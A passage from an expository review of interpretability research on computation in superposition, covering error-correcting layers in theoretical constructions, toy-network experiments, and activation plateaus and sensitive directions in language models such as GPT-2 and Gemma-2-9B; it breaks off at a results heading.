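0.03 × √(25 + 10,000 × 0.15²) ≈ 0.47,

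and including the error that each reading already had brings the total to about 0.5. The noise is now as large as the margin. After a third layer it is about 1.6, and each further layer multiplies it by about √(*m*/*d*), or 3.2.

A threshold prevents this growth if the features are sparse enough. If each layer outputs 1 for every reading above ½ and 0 for the rest, then with 9 active features, a false one appears about once in 7,000 layers. With 25, about four appear in the first layer, and later layers process them in the same way as real ones. The false features add to the interference, which creates more of them, so the number of active features rises from 25 to about 29, 40, 80 and then almost 400. Von Neumann's voting circuits fail in a similar way once their gates make too many errors.

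### A layer that computes ANDs

In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) worked out how a network could run a long computation on features in superposition. Their features are Boolean (0 or 1). They call a set of features ε-linearly represented if each has a readout direction that gives its value to within ε on every input. The usual, weaker requirement is that some threshold separates the 0s from the 1s, which allows readings arbitrarily close to the threshold. If two features have such readings, there may be no MLP layer that makes their AND separable, because a layer with finite weights cannot have an arbitrarily steep transfer curve.

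The construction starts with a layer that computes the AND of every pair of features. The AND of two features is 1 only when both are 1, and a single neuron can compute it as ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1). Using one neuron per pair would take *m*(*m* − 1)/2 neurons for *m* features. Hänni and colleagues instead connect each neuron to a random subset of the features and give it a bias of −1, so that it fires when at least two features in its subset are active. They read the AND of a pair by averaging the outputs of the neurons connected to both features.

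Other active features cause errors in this average. Suppose that each neuron connects to each feature with probability 2%, and that five features are active. If only one of them belongs to the pair, each of the other four connects to about 2% of the pair's neurons and makes them fire when they shouldn't. The computed AND is then about 0.08 instead of 0. If both members of the pair are active, the other three features raise the result from 1 to about 1.06. With more neurons, the connections can be sparser, which makes these errors smaller.

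For a fixed number of active features, the required width grows only as a power of log *m*, or roughly as √*m* if the inputs are also in superposition. These results describe very large networks. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that the first bound contains the eighth power of a logarithm, which for a million features is about 25 billion. The bound also contains a factor of 1/ε², so with ε = 0.1, and leaving out unknown constants, it comes to 2.5 trillion neurons. Using one neuron per pair of features would take only 0.5 trillion.

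### The correction layer

The outputs of an AND layer are slightly wrong, and a second AND layer would make them worse. Hänni and colleagues therefore insert a layer that computes nothing new and only cleans up the signal. It works in these steps:

1. The layer reads every feature along its current direction.
2. It sends each reading to a small random set of units, with a random sign of +1 or −1 on each connection. The first two steps are linear, so one matrix can do both and the layer never needs a separate unit for each feature.
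3. Each unit rounds its total to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2.

The rounding uses ReLUs. The function 3 × ReLU(*x* − ⅓) − 3 × ReLU(*x* − ⅔) is 0 up to *x* = ⅓ and 1 from *x* = ⅔ onward, like the transfer curve of the 3 V buffer. Adding shifted copies produces a staircase that maps any total within ⅓ of one of the whole numbers to exactly that number.

For example, suppose that 2 million features share a million dimensions and that four features are active. Each feature connects to about 500 units, and each unit to about 1,000 features. Each reading is off by about 0.002. Because the signs of these errors are random, the error in a unit's total is about √1,000 × 0.002 = 0.06. The margin of ⅓ is about five times as large, so nearly every unit rounds its total to the correct whole number.

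The features still overlap after this layer. Of the 500 units that belong to an inactive feature, about one also belongs to an active feature, so the inactive feature reads as about 1/500 = 0.002. The layer has returned the interference to the level caused by sharing units. If the preceding AND layer had raised the errors to 0.003, the output would be almost the same, because the errors would still be within the margin. Similarly, a digital gate's output voltage barely changes when the error in its input voltage is within the margin.

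The formal lemma assumes that *m* is at most about *d*^1.5 and that the incoming interference ε is at most about 1/√*d*. Under these conditions, there is a one-layer MLP that returns the same Boolean vector with interference ε/*c*, where *c* is a large factor that depends only on logarithms. The exponent 1.5 follows from the noise margin. For a fixed number of active features, each reading is off by about 1/√*d*, and each unit sums about *m*/√*d* readings with random signs. The sum is therefore off by about √*m*/*d*^0.75, which stays below a fixed margin only if *m* is less than about *d*^1.5.

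Constants matter a lot here too. With a million dimensions, *d*^1.5 is a billion, but a margin of five standard deviations limits the example to about 2.2 million features. Each rounding unit also takes eight ReLUs, so the layer has more ReLUs than features.

### Running a deep circuit

The main theorem uses a network that alternates AND layers with correction layers. If a Boolean circuit has *m* gates in each of its *L* layers, and at most *s* gates in any layer output 1, such a network can compute the circuit with 2*L* layers and a width of about *m*^(2/3) × *s*², apart from logarithmic factors. The depth *L* can be any fixed power of *m*. For a million gates per layer, *m*^(2/3) is 10,000, so the formula gives a width of 250,000 if *s* is 5. If *s* is 10, it gives a width of a million, which is no smaller than the number of gates per layer.

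The theorem requires sparsity throughout the circuit as well as at the input. This excludes, for example, a circuit with many gates that each turn on when a rare feature is absent, because nearly all of those gates would be active on every input. The theorem also requires interference to be small at the start, since a correction layer cannot recover a signal already outside the margin. Even when these conditions hold, the network may fail on a negligible fraction of inputs. Shi and colleagues say the proof is a sketch with draft supporting material.

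The networks in the theorem are plain stacks of MLP layers. In a transformer, a correction layer would also have to subtract the noisy original from the residual stream.

Hänni and colleagues' theorem shows that correction is sufficient, but they do not prove that every network computing in superposition needs it. They argue that errors could grow exponentially if their AND layers followed one another directly. They also show that a single layer can compute a shallow circuit by using ANDs of more than two features, although the required width grows exponentially with the circuit's depth. A model that needs only a few consecutive steps on any one set of features might therefore manage without correction.

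### Removing the noise completely

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) avoids the build-up of errors in a different way. Each stage of its network uses ReLU thresholds to recover exact 0s and 1s, then encodes them in superposition again for the next stage. This removes the error at every stage, so the network can have any number of stages.

Their method depends on how many outputs each input affects. In what they consider the most realistic case, where every input affects few outputs, the network gives each output its own set of neurons, called a computational channel. These sets overlap because there are fewer neurons than outputs. The network sends both inputs of an AND to its channel and computes the result there. For *m*′ ANDs, this takes about √*m*′ × log *m*′ neurons and a constant number of layers. The basic version allows only two active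 inputs. Allowing *v* of them makes the network about *v* × 2^*v* × log *m* times as large, and *v* × 2^*v* is 10,240 when *v* is 10.

Adler and Shavit also prove a lower bound on network size by counting. A network design that can compute any ordered list of *m*′ ANDs needs a different setting of its weights for each list, and there are at least *m*′! lists (the number of orderings of *m*′ items). For a million ANDs, distinguishing that many lists takes about 18.5 million bits, so a single square matrix of 8-bit weights would need about 1,500 rows and columns. A similar bound holds if the network may make some errors. Hänni and colleagues' pairwise-AND layer can be narrower because it always computes the same functions.

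Storing features requires far fewer dimensions than computing with them, since the number needed for storage grows only with log *m*′. The number of features a network can compute with is at most roughly the square of its width, even though it could store exponentially many.

### Whether training finds such solutions

These constructions show that suitable weights exist, but not that gradient descent finds them. Hänni and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights already makes all pairwise ANDs of sparse features readable. This is one reason to hope that gradient descent can find suitable weights, since training would not have to create the ANDs from scratch. However, being able to read an AND from a trained layer does not show that the model uses it, because the same test would succeed on a random layer.

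Experiments on small networks have found some solutions that resemble the theoretical constructions and others that differ. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, trained small networks on Boolean formulas and found overlapping channels in the signs of the weights, much like those in Adler and Shavit's construction. *Compressed Computation* (2025) reports on a network that was trained to compute all pairwise ANDs and learned a dense circuit. This circuit spreads each computation as widely as possible, unlike the sparse random connections in the theory. The network's inputs and outputs were not in superposition, so it had no incoming interference to correct.

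One of the four researchers behind the correction lemma later trained a network on the denoising step alone. The input was a long vector of 0s with two or three 1s, plus a little Gaussian noise on every entry, and the network had to output the clean vector. In one example, the input had 3,072 entries and the hidden layer only 1,024 neurons, so the features had to overlap. A network can get a low squared error by always outputting 0, which is correct for almost every entry, so the researcher rebalanced the loss to discourage this.

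Each hidden neuron applied the function tanh(*x*)³, which is flat near 0 and levels off at −1 and +1. It turns an input of 0.3 into 0.02 and an input of 1.5 into 0.74. The function therefore suppresses small disturbances even before training.

After training, the weights into the hidden layer formed three clusters, around 0 and roughly ±1.5. This resembles the random pattern of −1, 0 and +1 in the correction lemma. In a comparison network with more hidden neurons than features, the weights sat almost exactly at a few distinct values. In the network with superposition, they were scattered around the centre of each cluster. According to the researcher, this scatter arises because the network cannot make all the features orthogonal, so it ends up with an essentially random pattern of connections. Some features then overlap more than others, which pushes each weight slightly away from its cluster's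 centre.

The result shows that training can find a discrete code for removing noise. However, only the weights were shown to be nearly discrete, and the activations may not be. The researcher also chose the nonlinearity partly to simplify the theory, and the weights formed a less regular pattern with a more standard nonlinearity and loss. The network had only one hidden layer, so the experiment could not test whether training inserts correction between steps of a longer computation.

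### The compressed-computation dispute

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced a better-known test case, a small network that takes 100 inputs, most of them 0, and has to compute the ReLU of each one with only 50 ReLU neurons. If each neuron handled only one input, the network could compute 50 of the functions perfectly and ignore the rest, for an average squared error of 0.083 per active input. The trained network had a lower error, which seemed to show that it was computing in superposition. The researchers were cautious, however, because they suspected that the solution depended less on sparsity than computation in superposition should.

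Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a side effect of the design. The network places its inputs along 100 random directions in a residual stream of 1,000 dimensions, and the neurons add their output to this stream. The directions overlap slightly, so reading an input back also picks up small amounts of the others. To match its training target, the network has to cancel this mixture as well as compute the ReLUs. Bhagat and colleagues rewrote the task so that they could control the mixture separately:

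*y* = ReLU(*x*) + *Mx*,

where the matrix *M* describes the mixture. When they set *M* to zero, the network no longer beat the 0.083 baseline. A network trained with the mixture also fell back to the baseline as soon as they continued its training without it. Its advantage grew with the size of *M* up to a point, and its neurons worked mainly in a 50-dimensional subspace that *M* determines. A solution they built from *M* alone reproduced the general pattern, but it did not match the trained network's error, so part of the mechanism remains unexplained. The experiment still makes it unlikely that the network was computing 100 ReLUs in superposition.

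The loss function affects how many features the network learns. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the residual connection, which also removed the mixture, and trained the network on the fourth power of the error instead of the square. Suppose one network has an error of 1 on one feature and 0 on another, while a second network has an error of 0.8 on both. The squared errors add up to 1 and 1.28, so squared error favours the first network. The fourth powers add up to 1 and 0.82, which favours the second. Their network learned half of the 100 features and ignored the rest when trained on squared error, but learned all 100 about equally well with the fourth power. Every other exponent above 2 that they tried had a similar effect. Borobia and colleagues found the same contrast in a separate set of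 400 small networks.

The network that learned all 100 features represents each one with a codeword of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to ten to twelve codewords. An active feature excites the neurons in its codeword with a weight of about 0.34 and inhibits the others with a weight of about −0.02. The ReLU then sets the inhibited neurons to zero, and the output layer reads each feature from the neurons in its codeword.

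To test this description, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took the activation values that one feature produced and placed them on the codeword neurons of another. The second feature then had the strongest output for every pair with codewords of equal length. They also replaced all the weights with a formula that has only three adjustable numbers besides the list of codewords. The resulting network's loss was 1.13 times that of the trained network, compared with 28 times for a network that computes half of the features perfectly.

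This is good evidence that ordinary training can produce computation in superposition, at least in a small network with a suitable loss, but it is weaker evidence for error correction. The ReLU removes only some of the interference, by setting inhibited neurons to zero. The network limits the effect of the rest by making all its outputs too small, with an average slope of about 0.81 instead of 1. This reduces false readings on inactive features but moves active features further from their correct values. The code is also only partly discrete, because which neurons fire identifies the feature, while how strongly they fire still carries its graded value. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim leave open whether anything like the correction layers of Hänni and colleagues would appear in a deeper network.

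### From Boolean circuits to language models

The theorems and toy networks don't show that real language models compute this way. The correction layer works because a reading of 0.1 can only be a 0 with error added. If a feature's strength carries information, as position along the line attractor does in the sentiment networks, 0.1 may be the correct value, and rounding would erase it. A staircase with finer steps would preserve more of the value but tolerate less error. Hänni and colleagues acknowledge that features with several levels or continuous values may be common in real networks, and they consider it an open question whether even a significant fraction of features are sparse.

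The theory predicts that a network that corrects interference has to preserve changes along its own feature directions while suppressing small changes spread across many of them. Researchers can test this without knowing the circuit, and *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) looks for this difference in language models.

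## Flat regions in the response to small changes in activations

Small changes to a language model's activations often have little effect on its output until they reach a certain size, when the output starts to change quickly. Researchers call the region of little effect an activation plateau and the narrow zone at its edge a plateau boundary. The correction layers in the theory of superposition would produce this pattern, because they remove errors within their margin and pass on larger ones, but other mechanisms could produce it too.

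### Interpolating between two prompts

The basic experiment gradually turns one prompt's internal signal into another's. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, illustrate it with the prompts "The house was big" and "The house was in", which differ only in the last token. It has four steps:

1. Run both prompts and record the residual stream at the last token after an early layer. Tokens receive no information from later tokens, so the activations at all other positions are identical.
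2. Calculate a series of intermediate vectors leading from the first recording to the second.
3. Patch each intermediate vector into the model, run the remaining layers, and record the output.
4. Plot how close each output is to the two original ones.

If *A* and *B* are the original outputs and *x* is the output for an intermediate vector, the relative distance is

*d* = ‖*x* − *A*‖ / (‖*x* − *A*‖ + ‖*x* − *B*‖),

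where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. It is 0 at the first prompt and 1 at the second. If the remaining layers were linear, a vector 30% of the way along a straight path would give *d* = 0.3, and the plot would be a diagonal line. When there are plateaus, *d* stays near 0 at first, rises sharply somewhere along the path, and then stays near 1.

Halfway along a straight path between two equally long vectors at right angles, the intermediate vector is 29% shorter than either of them, which is an unusual length for a real activation. Shinkle and Heimersheim therefore moved along an arc and adjusted the length separately.

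Some pairs of prompts give nearly straight lines. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) compared similar and dissimilar pairs in Qwen2-0.5B. Two prompts about a house, one ending in "very" and the other in "in", gave two plateaus with a sharp jump between them. Two prompts about a dusty book, which gave off a cloud of "mist" in one and "dust" in the other, gave an almost straight line. They concluded that similar prompts probably lie in the same region and dissimilar ones in different regions. If so, the output still changes steadily within a region. That change may be small, though, because the plot is scaled to end at 1 however far apart the two outputs are.

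Janiak and colleagues suggest that the regions correspond to differences in meaning, but their larger test is also consistent with a simpler explanation, that the regions partly reflect which token the model has just read. They sorted pairs of unrelated book passages by the maximum slope of their curves. Pairs with a maximum slope below 1.2 consistently ended in the same token, and pairs with one above 10 ended in different tokens. Many of the low-slope pairs had little in common except a final "the" or a comma. The simpler explanation is plausible because, after only one layer, an activation probably still depends mostly on its own token.

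### The first results on GPT-2

The experiments began as a test of the theory of Hänni and colleagues. In the interim report *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) studied the 12-layer model GPT-2 small. They rotated an early activation in random directions while keeping its length fixed. They measured the change in the model's predictions with the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The predictions barely changed until a real activation was rotated by about 40°, which moves the vector by 68% of its length, but they began to change immediately when the rotation started from a random vector.

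The comparison with random vectors is necessary because every network has plateaus in a trivial sense. *Activation Plateaus in Residual Networks* (Nonaka, 2026) defines a plateau as the connected region around an activation in which the output stays within a chosen distance *r* of its original value. Any continuous function has such regions, and they grow with *r*. For example, if *r* is 1, the line *y* = 2*x* has a plateau of ±0.5 around every point. A plateau is therefore informative only if it is larger or flatter than expected from a linear response, a random starting point or an untrained network.

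KL divergence can also create the appearance of a plateau. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, found a step-like curve even when they changed the activation after the final layer, where no later layer could correct anything. KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change, so the curve starts out nearly flat. For example, if a model gives two tokens equal probability, raising the score of one by 0.1 produces a divergence of about 0.00125, while raising it by 1 produces about 0.12, nearly a hundred times as much.

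Giglemiani and colleagues therefore measured the distance between final-layer activations instead. Real activations still had more pronounced plateaus than random vectors, so the original finding does not depend on KL divergence. With this measure, however, the plateaus were sloped rather than flat. The distance rose linearly from the start, at a rate that varied from case to case, and then increased sharply.

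Heimersheim and Mendel acknowledged that the results might have a trivial explanation, which is that GPT-2 behaves strangely on vectors unlike those it normally produces. A reader of the report commented that the results would also follow if the model worked correctly and represented features as directions, with or without superposition. Heimersheim accepted that superposition was not the only possible explanation but thought the results still required some kind of error correction.

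### Effects of training and model size

Janiak and colleagues extended the work to Qwen2 and OLMo models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They took 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books, interpolated between their activations after the first layer, and measured the output at 50 points along each path. The curves were close to straight before training and became steeper as training progressed, so the plateaus are mainly a result of training. Larger models had steeper curves than smaller ones.

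Training could steepen the average curve by creating more regions or by sharpening the boundaries between existing ones. Janiak and colleagues coloured a two-dimensional slice through activation space according to how closely the model's output at each point matched its outputs for three real activations. In the untrained OLMo-7B, the colours blended smoothly. During training, they separated into solid patches with increasingly sharp edges, and in some slices a patch seemed to split in two. Both processes may therefore contribute to the steepening.

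Janiak and colleagues also compared plateaus with the pieces of a piecewise linear network. In a ReLU network, all inputs that switch on the same set of neurons form a region called a polytope, inside which the network is exactly linear. If plateaus were just polytopes, they would follow directly from the use of ReLUs. The researchers counted how many units in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B changed sign between two prompts. Typically hundreds or thousands did, although the output crossed only one plateau boundary. This suggests that a plateau spans many polytopes, but the evidence is indirect because nobody measured the size of the regions.

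Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but named Gemma as an exception. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* later found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B, so the exception may not apply to the whole family. The effect also weakens when the interpolation starts at a later layer. In Qwen2-1.5B, starting after the seventh layer gave smoother curves than starting after the first, although the smoother curves still had a clear jump.

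### Activations built from SAE directions

If an activation were just a sum of independent features, and later layers corrected errors in each feature separately, any realistic combination of features should have a plateau around it. Giglemiani and colleagues tested this with synthetic activations built from SAE directions. A typical real activation in their experiment combined about 21 of these directions, and the strongest accounted for about half of the total strength.

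They built the synthetic activations in several ways. One method replaced each active direction with another that is active about equally often, while keeping the original strengths. A more careful method also tried to preserve the angles between the strongest direction and the others. They then moved each synthetic activation towards a random vector and recorded how far it could move before the final-layer activation shifted by a distance of 20.

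Real activations could move furthest before the response changed much. Activations built by the careful method could move about as far as random vectors, and those built by the simpler method could not move as far. SAE reconstructions of real activations did have plateaus, so the SAE's errors were not the main reason the synthetic activations fell short. The plateaus seem to depend on which features occur together, or on some other relationship that the synthetic activations did not reproduce. This counts against the simplest version of feature-by-feature correction, unless the SAE directions differ from the features the model actually uses. The experiment covered only one layer of GPT-2 small, and even the careful method did not closely match the angles found in real activations.

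In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) found a related difference in larger models (Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B). They drew a circle through two activations, passed every point on it through several layers, and measured the output's speed, meaning how far it moved per degree. The layers stretch the circle where the speed is high, and stretch it less or compress it where the speed is low.

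Pairs of real activations lay in separate low-speed regions with a high-speed barrier between them. Finlayson and colleagues also made synthetic activations, either by drawing random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations or by shuffling coordinates among real activations. Pairs of either kind usually lay in a single low-speed region. A real pair had a higher barrier than a synthetic pair in about 94% to 99.6% of comparisons, depending on the model and the type of synthetic activation.

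Both studies found that matching simple statistics does not reproduce the structure around real activations, but they found different structure around the synthetic ones. Random vectors had weak plateaus or none in GPT-2, while in the newer models they lay in a low-speed region of their own, which two unrelated vectors could share. Low sensitivity to small changes is therefore weaker evidence of distinct states than a barrier between two activations. Finlayson and colleagues found no significant difference in speed between real and synthetic activations across a single layer, which suggests that the barriers build up over several layers.

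### How the layers create a plateau

Shinkle and Heimersheim traced this build-up in GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers. They first interpolated at an early layer and recorded the relative distance after each later layer. Each layer made the plateaus a little flatter and the boundary a little sharper. They then recorded only at the last layer and varied the layer where they interpolated. Interpolating earlier gave sharper boundaries. Finally, they kept the number of layers between interpolation and recording fixed and moved both through the model. Early layers sharpened the curve more than late ones, but plateaus appeared even near the end, so no single layer is responsible for them.

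To separate the effects of attention and the MLPs, they froze one kind of block at a time. In each layer, they replaced the block's output with its average over all the interpolation steps, so that it could not respond to the change. Freezing the MLPs removed the plateaus completely, so in this model the plateaus depend on the MLPs responding to the change. Freezing attention had only a small effect, although attention could have caused the plateaus, because its weights level off near 0 and 1 when one token's score is far below or far above the others.

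Normalisation was another possible cause. The residual stream becomes shorter near a plateau boundary, and rescaling a shorter vector to a standard size magnifies any change in it. Shinkle and Heimersheim repeated the experiment with a version of GPT-2 Large that has no LayerNorm, the model's normalisation step, and got almost the same curves. This does not fully rule out a role for LayerNorm in the original model, because the modified version started as an ordinary GPT-2 Large, and other parts may have taken over LayerNorm's function during further training after its removal.

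They then measured the sensitivity of each MLP using its Jacobian, the matrix of slopes that relates every output to every input. The overall size of this matrix peaked at the plateau boundary in layer after layer. Because the effects of successive layers roughly multiply, a modest peak in each layer can produce a very steep curve over the whole model. The curve for von Neumann's majority vote steepens in the same way, from a slope of 1.5 in the middle after one round to 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, after five. The comparison is loose, since the layers of a transformer have different weights and their curves may have different shapes.

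More neurons also switched on or off over a given distance at the boundary than elsewhere on the path, so a plateau boundary may be a place where the boundaries of many small polytopes lie close together. This result is approximate because GPT-2 uses a smooth activation function similar to the ReLU, and Shinkle and Heimersheim counted a neuron as on whenever its output was above zero.

### Comparison with a digital gate

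The interpolation curve is shaped roughly like a digital gate's transfer curve, and it becomes sharper with more layers, as it would with more gates in a chain. The curve is also some evidence of restoration, because relative distance measures error relative to the distance between two signals. If a vector starts 20% of the way to the other prompt's vector and its output has a relative distance of 0.02, the model has reduced the error tenfold by this measure.

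Plateaus do not prove contraction, because the relative error can fall without the error shrinking in absolute terms. Suppose two activations are 10 units apart and a disturbance moves one of them 1 unit towards the other. If later layers leave the disturbance unchanged but stretch the boundary until the activations are 50 units apart, the relative error falls from 10% to 2%. The Jacobian results are compatible with this, because the overall size of a Jacobian does not show whether an MLP's response cancels a disturbance in the residual stream or leaves it there.

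A gate also has two fixed output levels, whereas the levels in the interpolation experiment are the outputs for the researcher's two chosen prompts. Other prompts have their own plateaus, and nobody knows how many there are. If the model used discrete states, real activations would avoid the zones between plateaus. Finlayson and colleagues found that the real activations they sampled lay in low-speed regions, but they expect the pattern to be more complicated for very similar activations, such as those for one token in slightly different contexts. The nearly straight curve for "mist" and "dust" also suggests that the model can preserve gradual differences within a region.

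Researchers cannot yet treat the width of a plateau as a noise margin, meaning the amount of interference a network can tolerate, because interference between features may look nothing like the changes they make to activations. Some researchers think that plateaus come from a general robustness learned in training, not from error correction.

### Choosing a random direction

Besides plateaus, Heimersheim and Mendel reported that the output is more sensitive to changes in some directions than in others. It changed sooner when they moved a real activation towards another real activation than when they moved it towards a random vector. They took this as support for the theory, because the difference between two real activations should consist of a limited number of features, so each receives a larger share of the change. Lee and Heimersheim later found a flaw in this comparison in *Investigating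 Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024).

The problem is that moving an activation towards a target also removes part of the original. A vector that has moved a fraction *t* of the way from *x* to a target *y* is

*x* + *t*(*y* − *x*) = (1 − *t*)*x* + *ty*.

Halfway along, every feature in the original has lost half its strength, which could have a large effect by itself. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic had found that removing an SAE feature changes a model's output much more than doubling it does. A direction that also removes the original activation is therefore not comparable with one that only adds something new.

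Lee and Heimersheim instead used the difference between two other activations, *y*₁ − *y*₂, which they call a mixture. If activations are sums of features, a mixture is also a combination of features, but it does not systematically remove the original. They tested both kinds of direction on the sixth layer of GPT-2 small, using about 2 million tokens. On average, directions towards a target changed the predictions more than mixtures did. Mixtures of real activations had almost the same effect as mixtures of random vectors with matching mean and covariance, so the apparent advantage of real activations nearly disappeared.

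Heimersheim added a note to the interim report saying he was less confident in the result on sensitive directions. The correction does not affect the comparison between real and random starting points, which was a separate experiment. It is also not obvious why removing the original activation would favour real targets, since Heimersheim and Mendel removed it in both of the directions they compared. In the forum version of the study, Lee and Heimersheim report that the gap between targets and mixtures was minimal at another layer when they measured distances between late activations instead of KL divergence.

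Completely random directions are a poor baseline for a different reason. Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, but these directions are drawn uniformly from GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional space, without regard to that variation. Lee and Heimersheim found that they affected the predictions less than mixtures of random vectors with realistic covariance. Almost any direction that resembles the usual variation in activations will therefore seem to have an unusually large effect when compared with a completely random one.

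This weakened an earlier claim about SAEs. Wes Gurnee had found that replacing activations with their SAE reconstructions changed the model's predictions much more than moving the activations the same distance in a random direction. He called the errors pathological because they seemed to damage something the model especially relied on. Lee and Heimersheim reproduced the difference, but found that mixtures of the same length generally had effects much closer to those of the SAE errors. At the sixth layer, the effects were nearly equal. The agreement varied considerably between layers for reasons they could not explain, so the errors may still be unusual in parts of the model.

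The evidence that SAE features are especially sensitive directions also weakened. Every SAE tested had features with a larger average effect than completely random directions, but only some had features with a larger effect than mixtures. The effect was stronger for SAEs that use fewer features at a time. These SAEs may have found features that matter more to the model, or their feature directions may be closer to those along which activations vary most.

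The later paper *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* uses a stricter control. Researchers often estimate a feature's direction by taking pairs of prompts that differ in one concept, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", and averaging the differences between their activations. For comparison, the paper averages 30 differences between randomly paired activations. The resulting direction reflects the normal variation of activations, but the random pairs don't consistently differ in any one concept, so a difference in sensitivity is harder to attribute to covariance alone.

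## Whether correction favours the model's own feature directions

Activation plateaus could exist even in a network that has no special way of removing interference. The reader raised this objection to the interim report by Heimersheim and Mendel, and it rests on two assumptions. The first is that the model usually behaves correctly. Changing the worked examples before a multiple-choice question changes the activations slightly but not the right answer, so a model that answers correctly must respond in much the same way to many nearby activations. Training does not require this around random vectors, which no input produces. The second assumption is that later layers read features along particular directions. In GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, a random unit vector has a typical component of 1/√768, or about 0.036, along any one feature's direction. A random change therefore typically alters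 each reading by less than 4% as much as an equally long change along that feature's direction.

The objection explains why training would favour plateaus but, as Heimersheim replied, not how the layers produce them. Even so, a plateau alone cannot show that a network is removing interference, so a useful test needs a prediction that does not also follow from simple linear reading.

Heimersheim and Mendel had already suggested that if each feature has its own threshold, a change concentrated on one feature should leave the plateau sooner than an equally long change spread over several. Under linear reading, there would be no such difference. If two directions each cause a change of size 1 in the output, and those changes are at right angles, an even mixture of the same length also causes a change of size √(½ + ½) = 1.

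Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this prediction in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*. They use "feature-specific error correction" to mean that a model suppresses small changes less along feature directions than along mixtures of those directions.

### The plateau-breaking angle

The experiment rotates an activation towards a chosen direction while keeping its length fixed. If *a* is the activation and *d* is a unit vector at right angles to it, a rotation by the angle α gives

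*a*(α) = *a* cos α + ‖*a*‖ *d* sin α.

A 20° rotation in any direction weakens the original activation by 6%. This avoids the imbalance Lee and Heimersheim found in earlier comparisons, where some directions removed more of the original than others.

The researchers usually rotated the activation at layer 2 and measured how far the residual stream had moved by the second-to-last layer. They started from 30 anchors, each the activation at the last token of a five-token passage of web text, and took the median response at each angle. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest angle at which this median exceeds a threshold.

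They set the threshold separately for each pair of directions, at half the maximum response along the less responsive one. An earlier version used one threshold for all directions, but some directions were up to 70 times as sensitive as others by one measure. The least sensitive never reached the threshold, and the most sensitive crossed it almost immediately. The angle at which the response reaches half its maximum exists whether or not the curve starts with a flat region.

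The main example uses directions for wealth and gender in Gemma-2-9B. With the prompt "The other day I met someone who", a 30° rotation towards poverty made the model write about someone too poor to buy food. A 20° rotation towards the feminine end made it write about a woman with earrings, and a 30° rotation towards a combination of the two made it write about a homeless woman. The combination therefore also has a meaningful effect on the model's output, although the researchers note that successful steering does not prove that a direction is a feature.

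### The superellipse

To compare pure directions with mixtures, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim assume that the response to a change *v* has the form

*R*(*v*) = *F*(Σᵢ *w*ᵢ |*f*ᵢ · *v*|^*p*).

The *f*ᵢ are the favoured directions, *w*ᵢ is the sensitivity of *f*ᵢ, and *F* converts the total into a response. The exponent *p* determines how much the model favours a change concentrated on one direction.

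For a pair of directions, they vary the mixing angle φ from 0° (only the first direction) to 90° (only the second) and find the plateau-breaking angle α for each mixture. If α₁ and α₂ are the angles for the two pure directions, they plot

*X* = sin α cos φ / sin α₁ and *Y* = sin α sin φ / sin α₂.

Both pure directions are then at distance 1 from the origin, so differences in their individual sensitivity drop out. If the response model is right and other features contribute little, the points lie on the curve

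*X*^*p* + *Y*^*p* = 1,

which is a superellipse. For *p* = 2 it is a circle. For larger *p* it bulges towards the corner, and as *p* grows without limit it becomes a square. In that limit each direction has an independent threshold, and the plateau breaks only when one of the two components crosses its own.

An even mixture has *X* = *Y*, so 2*X*^*p* = 1, and its distance from the origin is √2 × *X* = 2^(1/2 − 1/*p*). The mixture has to go 6% further than a pure direction if *p* is 2.4, 12% further if *p* is 3, and 41% further as *p* goes to infinity. If both pure directions break the plateau at 20°, the mixture breaks it at 21.2°, 22.6° or 28.9° respectively. For wealth and gender, the fitted exponent was 2.40, and the points were on average 1.2% away from the curve. The resulting 6% bulge is small, but about five times the error of the fit.

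### Why an exponent of 2 is not enough

A response with *p* = 2 cannot favour more directions than the space has dimensions. In the earlier example of 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the typical overlap between two features was 0.03. If all features have a weight of 1, a unit change along one feature adds 1 to the sum through that feature and about 9,999 × 0.03² = 9 through the others, for a total of about 10. For a unit change in a random direction, each of the 10,000 features contributes 1/1,000 on average, which also adds up to 10, so the response does not favour the feature directions.

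Unequal weights do not solve the problem. With *p* = 2, the sum is a quadratic form, so at most 1,000 perpendicular axes and their sensitivities describe it completely. The weights can make some axes more sensitive than others, but 10,000 features cannot all lie on 1,000 axes.

Raising *p* makes the many small overlaps contribute less to the total. If the overlaps are roughly Gaussian, the totals for *p* = 3 are about 1.4 along a feature and 0.5 along a random direction. For *p* = 2.4 they are about 3.6 and 3.0, so a change along a random direction has to be only about 9% longer than one along a feature to produce the same response. An exponent slightly above 2 allows a network to favour all its features, but only weakly.

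A network with a separate dimension for every feature, and a threshold on each, would also have an exponent above 2. Such an exponent can therefore be evidence of thresholds along particular directions without showing that the model uses superposition.

### Results in language models

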